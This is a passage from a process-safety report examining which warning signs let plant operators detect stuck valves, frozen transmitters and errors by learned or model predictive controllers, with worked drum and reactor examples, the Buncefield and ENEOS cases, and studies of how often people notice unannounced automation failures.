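change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / cross-section

Take a transmitter that freezes at exactly 2 m. The controller receives an error of zero and holds the valve at 50%. When the inflow rises to 72 m³ an hour, the outflow stays at about 60, ignoring the slight extra pressure from the deeper liquid. After one hour:

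(72 − 60) × 1 / 20 = 0.6 m

The true level is 2.6 m, but the console still shows 2.0 m. If each flow meter is accurate to 1%, their combined error is at most about 1.3 m³ an hour, or 0.07 m of level, so meter error can't explain the gap. An alarm set for a 0.2 m discrepancy would sound after 20 minutes, and the drum would overflow after 200 minutes.

The calculation has to restart at intervals because meter errors alone could add up to 0.2 m in about three hours. If it restarts every two hours, an unrecorded gain of less than 2 m³ an hour would never reach the limit but could still fill the drum within a day. Many vessels also lack a meter on one of their lines, although flow meters are common overall. In a Honeywell sample of over ten thousand loops, flow loops made up 39% of the loops at an average site.

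The mass balance doesn't reveal a stuck valve when the instruments are working, because the rise in level exactly matches the one calculated from the flows. The table compares the signs of two failures. Times are in minutes from the valve failure in one column and from the rise in inflow in the other.

| Sign | Outlet valve fails shut | Level transmitter frozen at 2 m; inflow rises to 72 m³ an hour |
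|---|---|---|
| Deviation alarm, 0.3 m | 6 | Never |
| Output alarm, 90% | 16 or less | Never |
| High-level alarm on the controller's transmitter | 24 | Never |
| High-level alarm on its own transmitter | 24 | 120 |
| Valve opening against flow | About 1 | Never |
| Level against mass balance | Never | 20 |
| Overflow | 40 | 200 |

The times for the two calculations assume that software runs them continuously and raises an alarm. An operator who has to call up three displays and do the arithmetic may take hours, or may have no reason to do the check.

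### Field rounds and laboratory samples

An operator on a round can see the valve stem, read a local level gauge, and hear a pump running dry. These signs don't depend on the control system, so they can reveal a stuck valve or a frozen or biased transmitter, but the operator may not notice them in time. With a round every four hours, the chance that one falls within the 40 minutes between valve failure and overflow is about one in six. For the frozen transmitter, the chance is about five in six, provided the field operator compares the local gauge with the console reading. A local reading of 3 m may not look wrong to someone who doesn't know that the console shows 2 m.

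Laboratory samples reveal faults in loops that affect composition. If a temperature transmitter on a distillation column reads low, the controller overheats the column and the product drifts off specification while the temperature trend stays on its set point. If samples are taken every eight hours and analysis takes an hour, that fault could go undetected for nine hours. No sample would reveal the drum's rising level. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) nonetheless counts troubling readings and sample results, along with alarms, among the cues for a human protection layer. Readings and samples can work as cues where the process safety time is much longer than the interval between them.

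### When the alarm and the controller share a transmitter

If the drum's controller and high-level alarm share a transmitter and it freezes, the high-level, deviation and rate-of-change alarms will not sound. Operators cannot use the controller's output as an independent check either, because the controller calculates it from the same reading.

A transmitter bias can shorten the time an operator has to respond to an alarm, and it is hard to notice beforehand. Suppose the transmitter drifts over a month until it reads half a metre low. The controller keeps the reading at 2 m, so the true level settles at 2.5 m, and the alarm sounds when the true level is 3.7 m. If the outlet valve then fails shut, the operator has 6 minutes from the alarm instead of 16, which is less than the 10 minutes that reviewers allow for a decision on a complex unit. Operators can't detect a drift this slow from the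 mass balance, because the extra 10 m³ accumulated while about 43,000 m³ passed through the drum, and no ordinary pair of flow meters could resolve a difference of 0.02%.

A second transmitter with its own alarm restores the warning, and software can also compare the two readings and flag a difference. The transmitters must also have separate connections to the vessel. Bridges excludes shared root valves, which isolate an instrument from the vessel, and shared impulse lines. If both transmitters are on one impulse line and it plugs, both can freeze at the same value, and the comparison will show no difference.

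In 2005, a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England was filling with petrol when its gauge display went flat at 03:05, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the accident's causes. The gauge had stuck intermittently since August. All three of its alarms depended on the same reading, so none could sound. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the filling, but it was inoperable because nobody had fitted a padlock that held its test lever in place. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37.

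At Buncefield, a mass balance using the flow rate, the elapsed time and the tank's dimensions would have been enough to find the fault. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* gives a filling rate of 550 m³ an hour from about 03:00 and estimates that the tank was full by 05:20. In that time, about 1,280 m³ of petrol arrived, more than a fifth of the tank's 6,000 m³ capacity, while the level reading didn't move. But control-room staff had little control over the flow in two of the three pipelines that fed the site, lacked easy access to the information they needed to manage deliveries, and relied on alarms to prompt them. In the Texas City refinery accident earlier in 2005, liquid also went in with no credible change in level.

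### How long poor loops stay in service

Surveys of working plants give some idea of how often loop problems persist. The largest, by Desborough and Miller, covered 26,000 PID controllers across the continuous process industries around 2000. An algorithm compared each loop's variability and oscillation with practical expectations for its type of measurement.

| Class | Share of loops |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
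| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop | 36% |

"Open loop" means that the controller was in manual, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30% of the record. Some of these loops were in their normal state, but many of those in manual were obsolete or had an operating problem that prevented automatic control. Sluggish or oscillating loops generally fell into the "fair" and "poor" classes, and valve problems accounted for about a third of these.

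Each record is a snapshot, so the shares don't measure how long any loop had been performing badly. The evidence for long delays comes from how plants maintain their loops. A typical control engineer looked after 200 to 400 loops and often examined one only after an operator complained. At the Durban refinery, most control valves could be serviced only during shutdowns, every two or three years. At another site, an environmental team tightened the packing around leaking valve stems, which made the valves stick, and operators complained of sluggish control weeks later. Earlier studies had also found about a third of loops acceptable, and Desborough and Miller saw no improvement in seven years.

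Later accounts are mixed. IEEE Control Systems Society's *Controller Performance Monitoring* (2019) still puts the share of satisfactory loops at 40% and says maintenance is rather infrequent. Horch writes in *Control loops*, an article for the automation company ABB, that most plants have too many loops for one service engineer to maintain each at least every six months. Nash, by contrast, reports large improvements. In data from 116 plants, 14% of controllers spent most of their time out of their normal mode, 20% needed tuning and 5% had excessive valve sticking. A 1993 article had claimed that over 30% were in manual and 65% were poorly tuned.

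Nash heads a company that sells loop-monitoring software, and the 116 plants are its customers. Plants that pay to monitor their loops probably maintain them better than most. Honeywell also had a monitoring service to sell. The 1993 figures were one consultant's observations, and Nash defines a loop out of normal mode differently from Desborough and Miller, so the fall from 36% to 14% isn't a measured trend.

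The more serious limit for a hazard review is that neither Nash nor Desborough and Miller recorded when a dangerous failure began or when an operator noticed it. A sluggish loop may run for months because it does little harm, but a drum that is filling too high sets off an alarm if its transmitter works. In *The current state of control loop performance monitoring*, Bauer, Horch and colleagues (2016) surveyed which faults are most frequent and which can be detected, but their respondents were users of monitoring software, so the results concern a different kind of detection from an operator's.

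Some of the 36% in open loop are there because someone noticed a fault and switched the loop to manual, and the plant then left the fault in place. AIChE treats continuous operation in manual as a key sign of a problem loop, because operators quickly lose patience with controllers that work badly. AIChE says other loop problems are less obvious to plant staff.

To be noticed, a new fault has to stand out from the faults already on the console. With the shares from Desborough and Miller's survey, a unit with 300 loops would have 108 in open loop and another 96 performing fairly or poorly. With Nash's lower figure, 42 would still spend most of their time out of normal mode. An operator on that unit has little reason to treat a loop in manual, or an output at its limit, as a sign of a new fault.

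## Which warning signs remain when a learned controller errs within normal operating ranges?

A stuck valve or frozen transmitter leaves a mismatch in the readings, but a learned controller may choose a wrong output without creating one. The loop stays in automatic, the output keeps moving, and every reading on the console may be accurate. Whether any warning sign remains for the operator depends on how the error arises and how it affects the process.

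### How a learned controller comes to choose a wrong output

Some errors arise when the plant enters conditions that the training data or the simulator did not cover. Suppose engineers trained the drum's controller on inflows between 40 and 70 m³ an hour, and the site then connects a second feed line that brings the inflow to 85. The network still returns a valve opening, as it does for any input, but training did not constrain its output at that inflow. Model predictive control (MPC) has a similar weakness. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, note that a plant sometimes runs in regimes that the controller's designers left out, and that the controller's moves can be completely inappropriate after a failure.

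Conventional loops rest on assumptions too. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, describe a case from their refinery visits. In a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products over hot catalyst, one loop holds the temperature by admitting more catalyst when the temperature falls. A faulty blower cut the combustion air by half, which also lowered the temperature. The loop assumes normal air flow but does not measure it, so it would add catalyst, which would cool the unit further. An engineer can find this assumption in the loop drawing, which shows one measurement, one valve and no air flow. A learned controller's equivalent assumption lies in the range of its training data, and perhaps nobody has written it down.

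A biased input can also cause such an error. If the drum's inflow meter reads 57 m³ an hour when 60 is entering, and the network has learned to match the outflow to the inflow, the drum fills by 3 m³ an hour. A PID level controller that ignores the inflow would correct this through its summed error. Some learned controllers also act on quantities that nobody measures. Devarakonda and colleagues describe controllers that estimate hidden process states with statistical filters or recurrent neural networks, and an error in such an estimate may not appear on any operator's trend. Where an analyser measures the same quantity, comparing the two can reveal an error in either. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* makes this point about MPC, which often runs on estimates between laboratory-type analyses that can take more than 15 minutes each. A large gap between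 estimate and analyser often means the analyser is wrong.

The plant also changes after training. Boder, in *Switching off*, a consultant's account of why operators turn advanced controls off, says that an initially correct model can stop matching the plant when the unit runs at a different feed rate. Oil & Gas Journal says that even a fouled heat exchanger can degrade a model, and that MPC applications commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. That figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a trade article whose second part presents a software remedy. A network trained on a simulator could degrade in the same way, because the simulator represents the plant as it was when engineers built it.

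Last, a controller can err because its objective omits a hazard. Boder's first example of a reason for switching off a controller is a missing key constraint, which may have been absent from the start or may have become important later. Boder recommends that the designers go through with several shift operators how they run the unit by hand and which limits they watch. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to reflect that knowledge. Ranjan and Kaisare's simulated plant contains reactors in which the wanted product turns into an unwanted by-product at high temperature. A colder reactor leaves feed unreacted, and a reward that penalised only the by-product would favour a colder reactor regardless of what happened to that feed.

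### A drum that drains too slowly

Take the drum with a steady inflow of 60 m³ an hour, and suppose that its learned controller drains 3 m³ an hour too little. The valve passes 1.2 m³ an hour for each point of opening, so the whole error is an output of 47.5% instead of 50%. Starting from 2 m, and with the error constant:

rate of rise = 3 / 20 = 0.15 m an hour

time to the alarm at 3.2 m = 1.2 / 0.15 = 8 hours

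time from alarm to overflow = 0.8 / 0.15 = 5 hours 20 minutes

The operator has 320 minutes to respond, and the slowest response in the time test took 18 minutes. The alarm works even if it shares the controller's transmitter, because the transmitter is working correctly, and the response is still to stop the feed. The review can therefore still give a tenfold credit for this error if the alarm and the response pass the other tests.

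A larger error does not change this conclusion much. The drum holds 16 m³ between the alarm and the rim, and 60 m³ an hour flows in. The worst any controller can do is shut the outlet, which would fill that space in 16 minutes. The stuck valve that the review has already analysed takes the same time, so the learned controller adds new causes of high level but none that act faster.

Whether an operator notices the error before the alarm depends partly on the time span of the trend display. On a one-hour trend with a scale of 0 to 4 m, the level rises by less than 4% of the display's height. On an eight-hour trend it rises by 30%, which is hard to miss. The level takes 13 hours 20 minutes from start to overflow, which is longer than a twelve-hour shift, so at least one handover occurs in that time. The incoming operator may take the level at handover as normal.

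The level may also stop rising before it reaches the alarm. If the network opens the valve a little wider as the level rises, the drum could settle at 3 m and stay there for weeks. If the outlet valve then failed shut, the drum would overflow in 20 minutes instead of 40. The alarm would sound after 4 minutes, still leaving the operator 16 minutes before overflow. The hidden error halves the process safety time but does not shorten the time after the alarm, because the alarm measures the level, which is what the error changed.

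### Why the valve and the flow still agree

The comparison of valve opening with measured flow caught the drum's stuck valve within about a minute. With the learned controller's error, the expected flow at the commanded opening is:

80 × 0.475 × √(1.8 / 0.8) = 57 m³ an hour

The flow meter also reads 57, because the valve has faithfully executed a bad command.

The mass balance is also consistent. An inflow of 60 and an outflow of 57 should raise the level by 0.15 m in an hour, and the transmitter shows that rise. On a conventional loop, this agreement among all the instruments would be good evidence that nothing is wrong.

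The mismatch can return, depending on what caused the error. If the inflow meter reads 57 m³ an hour while 60 enters, the calculated level stays constant while the real level rises by 0.15 m an hour. With the alarm limit of 0.2 m used earlier, the biased meter would trigger the mass-balance alarm after 80 minutes, more than six hours before the high-level alarm. A worn valve is harder to detect. If it passes 57 m³ an hour at an opening that should give 60, the difference of 3 is well within a limit of 10.

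### Little to compare without a set point

An operator can check a PID level loop by seeing whether the level is at its set point and, if it is too high, whether the output is moving to bring it down. These checks require a stated target and a controller whose direction of action is fixed.

A learned controller might be rewarded for keeping the drum level between 1 and 3 m while smoothing the flow to the next unit. If the level is 2.6 m and the valve is slightly closed, the controller may be correctly absorbing a surge or may have misjudged the outflow, and the console looks the same in either case.

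Operators can also use the set point to intervene. When the cracker lost half its air, the official procedure was to enter an abnormally low temperature set point so that the loop would stop adding catalyst. Krebsbach and Musliner observe that the operator needs a mental model of both the plant and the controller to do this. If a learned controller has no set point, the operator can only override its output or switch it off.

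Some designs keep more of the old warning signs. An advanced controller can write set points for ordinary PID loops, which leaves the operator a target and a measurement for each loop, or it can move the valves directly. The learned controller at ENEOS moves the valves directly, according to *AI's use in chemical plant operations*, a Hydrocarbon Processing interview with a manager at the automation company Yokogawa. Keeping the PID loops helps the operator see that a valve has failed to follow, but it does not show whether the target was sensible.

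### A reactor that runs too cold

The controller's error is easier to detect in the drum because the alarm measures the level, which is also what the controller gets wrong. In a stirred reactor, the danger may lie in a quantity that no display shows. Like the drum, the reactor described next is hypothetical.

Feed enters a well-mixed, cooled vessel at a concentration of 4 kmol/m³ and stays there for 2 hours on average. It reacts in proportion to its concentration, with a rate constant *k* of 9.5 per hour at 90 °C. The activation energy, which sets how strongly the rate depends on temperature, is 80 kJ/mol. Without cooling, each kmol/m³ that reacts would heat the contents by 55.6 °C. A high-temperature alarm sounds at 98 °C, and the contents begin to decompose at 110 °C. The plant makes several grades at temperatures between 65 and 95 °C, so any reading in that range is normal.

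The learned controller lets the temperature slide from 90 to 70 °C over five days, for instance because its reward penalises by-products and ignores unreacted feed. In steady operation, the unreacted feed in the vessel is:

unreacted feed = 4 / (1 + 2*k*)

The rate constant at another temperature follows from the Arrhenius equation, with *T* in kelvin:

*k* = 9.5 × exp[(80,000 / 8.314) × (1/363.15 − 1/*T*)]

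At 70 °C this gives a rate constant of 2.03 per hour. Unreacted feed rises from 4/20, or 0.20 kmol/m³, to 4/5.06, or 0.79.

Now suppose that a power failure stops the cooling and the feed together. The unreacted feed goes on reacting and heats the contents to a peak:

peak temperature = starting temperature + 55.6 × unreacted feed

| Reactor temperature | Unreacted feed, kmol/m³ | Peak after cooling and feed stop |
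|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 0.20 | 101 °C |
| 80 °C | 0.40 | 102 °C |
| 75 °C | 0.57 | 106 °C |
| 70 °C | 0.79 | 114 °C |

The first 10 °C of drift barely changes the peak temperature, but the next 10 °C raises it by about 12 °C, enough to pass the decomposition temperature. A colder reactor looks safer on the console, but it accumulates unreacted material that can fuel a later upset.

The contents heat at a rate of *k* times the gap between the present and peak temperatures, which is about 4.5 °C a minute at 98 °C. Integrating from the alarm at 98 °C to decomposition at 110 °C gives 3.1 minutes. That is less than the 5 minutes Bridges and colleagues allow for even the simplest decision, so operator response earns no credit.

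The minutes before the alarm don't help the operator much. After the cooling stops, the temperature takes about 8 minutes to climb from 70 °C back to its previous value of 90 °C, and another 2 to reach the alarm. A separate alarm for loss of cooling flow would warn the operator earlier and allow about 13 minutes in all, still short of the 15 that the screening test requires.

These figures assume perfect mixing, a single reaction, no heat loss, no heat absorbed by the vessel and no thermometer lag. Some of these assumptions overstate the danger and others understate it. If the vessel's steel stored a tenth as much heat as its contents, the peak would fall to about 110 °C and decomposition would be marginal. If the thermometer lagged by a minute, the alarm would sound after the true temperature had passed 102 °C, leaving about 2 minutes.

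The hazard review could have been correct when the team wrote it. If cooling and feed are lost at 90 °C, the temperature rises to 101 °C, so the row for that cause needs no operator response. The controller's drift causes no harm itself but makes that row wrong, and the team might never connect a cooling failure with a change of temperature controller.

The error sends four times as much unreacted feed to the recovery equipment downstream, where someone may well ask why. It also reduces the reactor's cooling duty, by about 9% if the feed enters at 25 °C, but people rarely worry about a smaller cooling load.

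### Sign by sign

The table shows whether each warning sign that operators use on conventional loops appears for the two errors before the reactor loses its cooling.

| Sign | Drum, drained 3 m³/h too little | Reactor, drifting from 90 to 70 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lost or out-of-range signal | None; the signal is valid | None; the signal is valid |
| High alarm | Survives; sounds after 8 hours | None; the temperature is falling |
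| Deviation alarm | Survives only if the plant sets a target; 0.3 m takes 2 hours | Survives only if the plant sets a target |
| Rate-of-change alarm | None; 0.15 m an hour | None; 4 °C a day |
| Output frozen or at its limit | None; 47.5% | None |
| Loop out of its normal mode | None | None |
| Flat line, jump or saw-tooth in the trend | None; a slow ramp | None; a slow ramp |
| Valve opening against flow | None; both give 57 m³/h | None |
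| Mass balance | None, unless a flow meter caused the error | None; total flows still balance |
| Second transmitter | None; both agree | None; both agree |
| Field round | The local gauge matches the console | The local thermometer matches the console |
| Laboratory sample | None | Survives if the laboratory measures unreacted feed |

The warning signs that remain are those that measure the harmful quantity directly or compare the process with an outside standard. Signs that compare one part of the loop with another fail almost completely, although they give the earliest warning of a stuck valve or a frozen transmitter. A field operator who reads the expected temperature on a local thermometer may even make the control room more confident that nothing is wrong.

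For the drum, the remaining alarm is enough. For the reactor, the best remaining sign is a laboratory result, which might arrive every eight hours. The drift takes days, so there is time to act if the person who reads the result knows what 0.79 instead of 0.20 implies. The high alarm becomes relevant again only once the cooling has failed and 3 minutes remain. The review team would have to credit the sample instead of the alarm, and give the sample its own limit, written response and training.

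### What operators made of model predictive control

Since model predictive control (MPC) entered refineries around 1980, operators have worked with controllers whose moves they can't easily predict. Their experience shows what happens when a console displays an automatic system's moves without the reasons for them. It is an inexact precedent for learned controllers, because an engineer can read an MPC's model and limits.

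Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed the mental work of supervising model predictive controllers. They found that the usual displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not effectively support operators in monitoring, diagnosing or adjusting the controllers, so they designed a new one. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues reported hearing from industry contacts that plants had adopted the new display less widely than expected, and judged that many of the problems remained two decades later.

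Part of the difficulty is the number of trends to check. The controller on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in Canada has more than 100 variables, each with a measurement, a target, an upper limit and a lower limit, so an investigation could involve over 400 trends. Some faults stand out, such as a target that bounces between its limits. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, many others are not visually obvious to someone who doesn't know what the designers meant the controller to do. In one of their plots, a distillation column's pressure drop is at its limit only part of the time, and a user can't tell from the plot alone whether it is normal for the pressure drop to be both at the limit and away from it.

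Correct moves can also look wrong to operators. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, give an example from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the moisture of the sheet at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. Two separate loops would return the first moisture to its set point and leave the second well off. The model predictive controller lets the first drift below its set point so that the second can come closer. An operator used to single loops may conclude that the controller has overreacted. Forbes and colleagues expect larger systems to be much harder to explain than this one, which has two inputs and two outputs.

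Forgotten limit changes can also make a controller behave oddly. Elnawawi and colleagues cite Guerlain and colleagues' account of how staff tighten, or clamp, a variable's limits because of a faulty instrument or a local problem. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then nobody may remember to restore the limits. Each clamped variable reduces the controller's freedom, and the controller may respond with an undesirable move, such as changing the feed rate. Boder was once called to a cracker where the optimiser had been off for quite a while because operators had gradually clamped most of the limits until it had no room left to optimise. Boder says that operators sometimes cause such problems without realising it, and calls clamping the most common issue with these controllers.

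Forbes and colleagues describe two ways operators react when they don't understand or trust the controller. Some turn it off whenever a move puzzles them, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others give it all responsibility and blame it for every process problem. Neither habit supports a detection credit. Operators in the first group will stop some real errors but also many correct moves, so they will face pressure to stop interfering, and those in the second group no longer check the controller.

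There is also evidence that operators detect controller errors. Oil & Gas Journal calls trained operators invaluable at spotting trouble early, and says they quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes towards limits that make no sense to them. Boder lists several good reasons for switching a controller off, including a wrong model and a wrong optimisation, and in those cases the operators had noticed a real problem. But they mostly notice controllers that make the unit awkward to run. The reactor's drift towards 70 °C is smooth and undemanding, so there is little to annoy them.

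Even after someone notices a problem in a large MPC, finding the cause can take days or even weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal, with an engineer looking through tens or hundreds of trends. In Forbes and colleagues' monitoring scheme, operations staff check daily to weekly how much of the time the controller is in service, while engineers review the core technology monthly to quarterly. An error inside the normal range does not reduce the controller's time in service, so it could go undetected until the engineers' review.

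Handover adds a further risk. Krebsbach and Musliner report that advanced control pushes a plant towards the edges of its permitted region, because operating there is more profitable, and that operators typically turn it off in an upset. They must then begin recovery with little room for error and without knowing how close the plant is to the edge. In Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC*, a practitioner adds that operators quickly lose their sense of how far to move each variable by hand. Krebsbach and Musliner call their evidence anecdotal, and they were developing an alternative system themselves, but the reactor figures show the same pattern. The operator who takes over at 70 °C has four times the usual unreacted feed to deal with.

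Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) found few studies that systematically measure the trouble operators have with model predictive control (MPC). To fill that gap, they built a simulated plant with two reactors, a separator, a realistic console and keystroke logging. Their abstract gives no detection rates. Experience with MPC therefore supports the claim that operators struggle to judge an opaque controller, but it does not give a rate of missed errors that a hazard review could use.

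Errors in a learned controller could be easier or harder for operators to notice than errors in an MPC. An MPC publishes predictions that an operator can compare with what the process then does, and Boder treats a large gap as a sign that the model is wrong. A policy network that maps measurements straight to valve positions makes no such predictions unless its designers add them. But a learned controller with a small job, such as two valves on one column, is much easier to watch than an MPC with 100 variables.

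### The ENEOS record

ENEOS Materials uses a learned controller to run two valves on a butadiene purification tower at its Yokkaichi plant in Japan, with good results so far. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports a talk on the project by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company. Operators had been adjusting the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the tower level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible, a task that conventional control had not managed to automate.

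The company and Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Engineers checked the controller's actions and trained it further when they could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller then operated the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed in service, and operators could stop the controller and return to conventional operation at any time.

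From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. It then coped with a year in which temperatures varied by about 40 °C between summer and winter and the feed changed from day to day. Steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions were about 40% lower than under manual control. According to Sakura, it has now run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model.

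This is real evidence against the fear that a learned controller must soon go wrong when the plant changes around it. It has limits as evidence for a hazard review. The figures are the company's own, and Yokogawa, which supplied the technology, sponsored the coverage. They also describe one tower. If problems occurred at random with a constant yearly rate, four years without any would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as:

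−ln(0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.75 a year

HSE's floor for an ordinary control system is about 0.1 failures a year. Showing that a learned controller does as well would take about 30 years without a failure on one tower, or three years on ten similar ones.

The count also includes only problems that somebody recognised. A period of wrong but harmless operation, like the drum's at 3 m, would not appear in it. The record also doesn't measure how well operators detect errors. They did not take over during the 35 days, and Control Global's account describes no test in which the controller was deliberately made to err. The six months of review, when operators compared each recommendation with what they would have done themselves, may have been the most informative period, but the account does not include the number they rejected.

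Before the change, operators adjusted a valve every 15 minutes, which made somebody look at the tower level 96 times a day. They no longer have that task to bring them back to the display, but Yokogawa's manager told Hydrocarbon Processing that staff still need to monitor the controller from the control room, as they do with PID and advanced control.

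## How often do people notice automation failures that no alarm announces?

The published accounts of the ENEOS controller do not include a rate at which operators notice its errors. Psychologists have measured such rates in other settings since the 1960s by making automation fail while students and pilots used it and recording who noticed. If people miss more than about 10% of unannounced failures, the operator layer can't be credited with a tenfold risk reduction, however reliable the equipment. Most of the experiments lasted only a few hours, with failures minutes apart, whereas a plant operator watches a slow process for months.

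### Controlling by hand and watching an autopilot

In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) compared steering with monitoring by having five flight students follow a moving target on a screen with a joystick or watch a simulated autopilot do so. About five times in each two-and-a-half-minute trial, the computer changed how the cursor responded, making it harder to hold steady. The students pressed a trigger when they noticed, and only presses within six seconds of the change counted.

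Averaged over the five students, the watchers caught about 69% of the changes, and the students in control caught about 48%. But the watchers took clearly longer and gave slightly more false alarms. Wickens and Kessel scored speed and accuracy together and judged manual control the better mode. A reviewer might reverse that judgement for a plant where operators have hours to respond, because a missed failure there can do far more harm than a few seconds of delay.

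The same students had worked in both modes, so what they learned at the joystick could have helped them as watchers. Kessel and Wickens avoided this problem in *The Internal Model* by dividing 18 students into three groups. The students in control were both faster and more accurate than the watchers, and the gap was about five times as large as in the earlier study. After three days, the groups that had begun in one mode moved to the other. Students who had first controlled the system by hand were better watchers than students who had only watched. Students who had first practiced watching got no lasting benefit from it when they later took control.

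Kessel and Wickens explain the result through an internal model, a person's learned sense of how a system normally responds. Someone moving the joystick knows which cursor movements were responses to the hand and which were disturbances. Someone only watching has to guess, so their idea of normal behaviour is less precise and a change has to be larger for them to notice it. Kessel and Wickens first thought that the feel of the stick supplied an extra cue. *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of the failure-detection experiments, reports that they later removed the stick's resistance and detection did not suffer.

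In other experiments, people noticed failures better when watching than when controlling. Gawron describes one by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulator with no visibility. The pilots missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand, never on one the autopilot controlled. To reconcile the two sets of results, the engineer William Rouse suggested that controlling helps if the task itself supplies cues to the failure and leaves enough attention free to use them. Landing with no visibility leaves little attention free, which would explain the pilots' results.

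By Rouse's test, manual control seems to have helped the operators of the butadiene tower at ENEOS. They adjusted a valve every 15 minutes, which is a light load, and saw how the tower responded each time. If the students' result carries over, those operators would supervise the learned controller better than anyone hired after it took over. That is far from certain, because the students tracked a cursor for only a few days and had seconds to respond.

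### Gauges and pumps under automatic control

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues came closer to control-room work in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). Their participants simultaneously tracked a target, watched four gauges for out-of-range readings, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a specified level, all on one screen.

In the first of two experiments, software took over one of the three jobs for part of the time and made small errors. The target drifted slowly, the software responded late to a faulty gauge, or it left a pump running too long. The researchers asked participants to note any such errors and report them afterwards. Participants reported 50% of the errors in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management.

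The fuel result is the closest match in these experiments to the drum's learned controller. Software controlling a liquid level made slight errors, nothing alerted people to the errors, and people reported a quarter of the cases. The result comes from only six people, who had to remember what they had seen until the end of a ten-minute block. The errors also did no harm, so the participants had little reason to look for them.

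The second experiment tested whether people monitor software less closely when its reliability is constant. Twenty-four adults tracked the target and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges. Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. For one group, the software detected the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 of 16 for half the group and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the other group, it alternated between these two levels.

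The two groups began at about the same level, but from the second block on, the group with constant reliability did significantly worse. After four blocks, the group with changing reliability was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the software off, so participants had to detect every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but still did not catch up. All participants had been told at the start that the software was not completely reliable.

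Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported a fuller version with 40 participants and found the gap after about 20 minutes. The problem appeared when people had other tasks to do, which matters for a control room. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected the software's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

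Pilots have done poorly on similar tasks. Gawron summarises later work by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine display themselves, and under 40% when software monitored it for them. The figure for pilots was under 60%.

These participants faced failures at a rate no plant would tolerate. The more reliable software missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. A control loop that fails once in ten years fails about a million times less often. The high failure rate makes the experiment easier than the plant, but the ten-second limit makes it harder. Someone who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch only half of the malfunctions that last 10 seconds, but nearly all of those that last an hour.

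Many researchers call the constant group's poor performance "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who object that the word blames the operator for failing to detect signals. To show that people look too seldom, one must know how often they ought to look. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works this out by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In that model, the best sampling strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability, but people who worked with constant, highly reliable automation had used a strategy with a higher penalty. On that analysis, the automation's steady good record made their monitoring worse.

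The level of reliability may matter as well as its steadiness, but the findings disagree. In the 1992 experiment, people were equally bad at finding the malfunctions the software missed, whether it caught 9 of 16 or 14 of 16. Gawron cites another experiment in which people detected fewer failures as reliability rose. If the second finding holds on a plant, it undermines the LOPA calculation, which treats the failure frequency and the operator's PFD as unrelated. Suppose a better controller cuts failures from 0.1 to 0.01 a year, but operators who now trust it miss 60% of them instead of 30%. Undetected failures then fall from 0.03 to 0.006 a year, a fivefold reduction in risk from a tenfold reduction in controller failures.

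### Autopilots that go dead or drift

In a 1968 study that Gawron describes, Vreuls and colleagues made autopilots fail during simulated final approaches. Some went dead and stopped correcting, while others drifted at a quarter of a degree a second. Pilots missed 39 of 216 dead autopilots and 5 of 216 drifting ones. Without a warning light, they took nearly 16 seconds on average to notice a dead autopilot and about 7 to notice a drifting one. A caution light reduced the misses.

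The dead autopilot is like the drum's outlet valve stuck half open, because neither failure shows until a disturbance arrives. Pilots missed 18% of the failures. If the trials were independent, the true rate is probably between 13% and 23%, and even the low end exceeds the 10% that a tenfold credit allows. Some pilots who did notice then disengaged the wrong axis or switched off the whole autopilot, and a reviewer would have to add those errors to the misses.

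People take longer to notice a failure when it moves the aircraft slowly. Gawron reports a simulator study by Beringer and Harris of 24 pilots with 290 to 10,000 flight hours. When the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft, the pilots responded in 1 to 5 seconds. When the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly, they took 13 to 263 seconds, and a hazard review has to allow for the slowest response.

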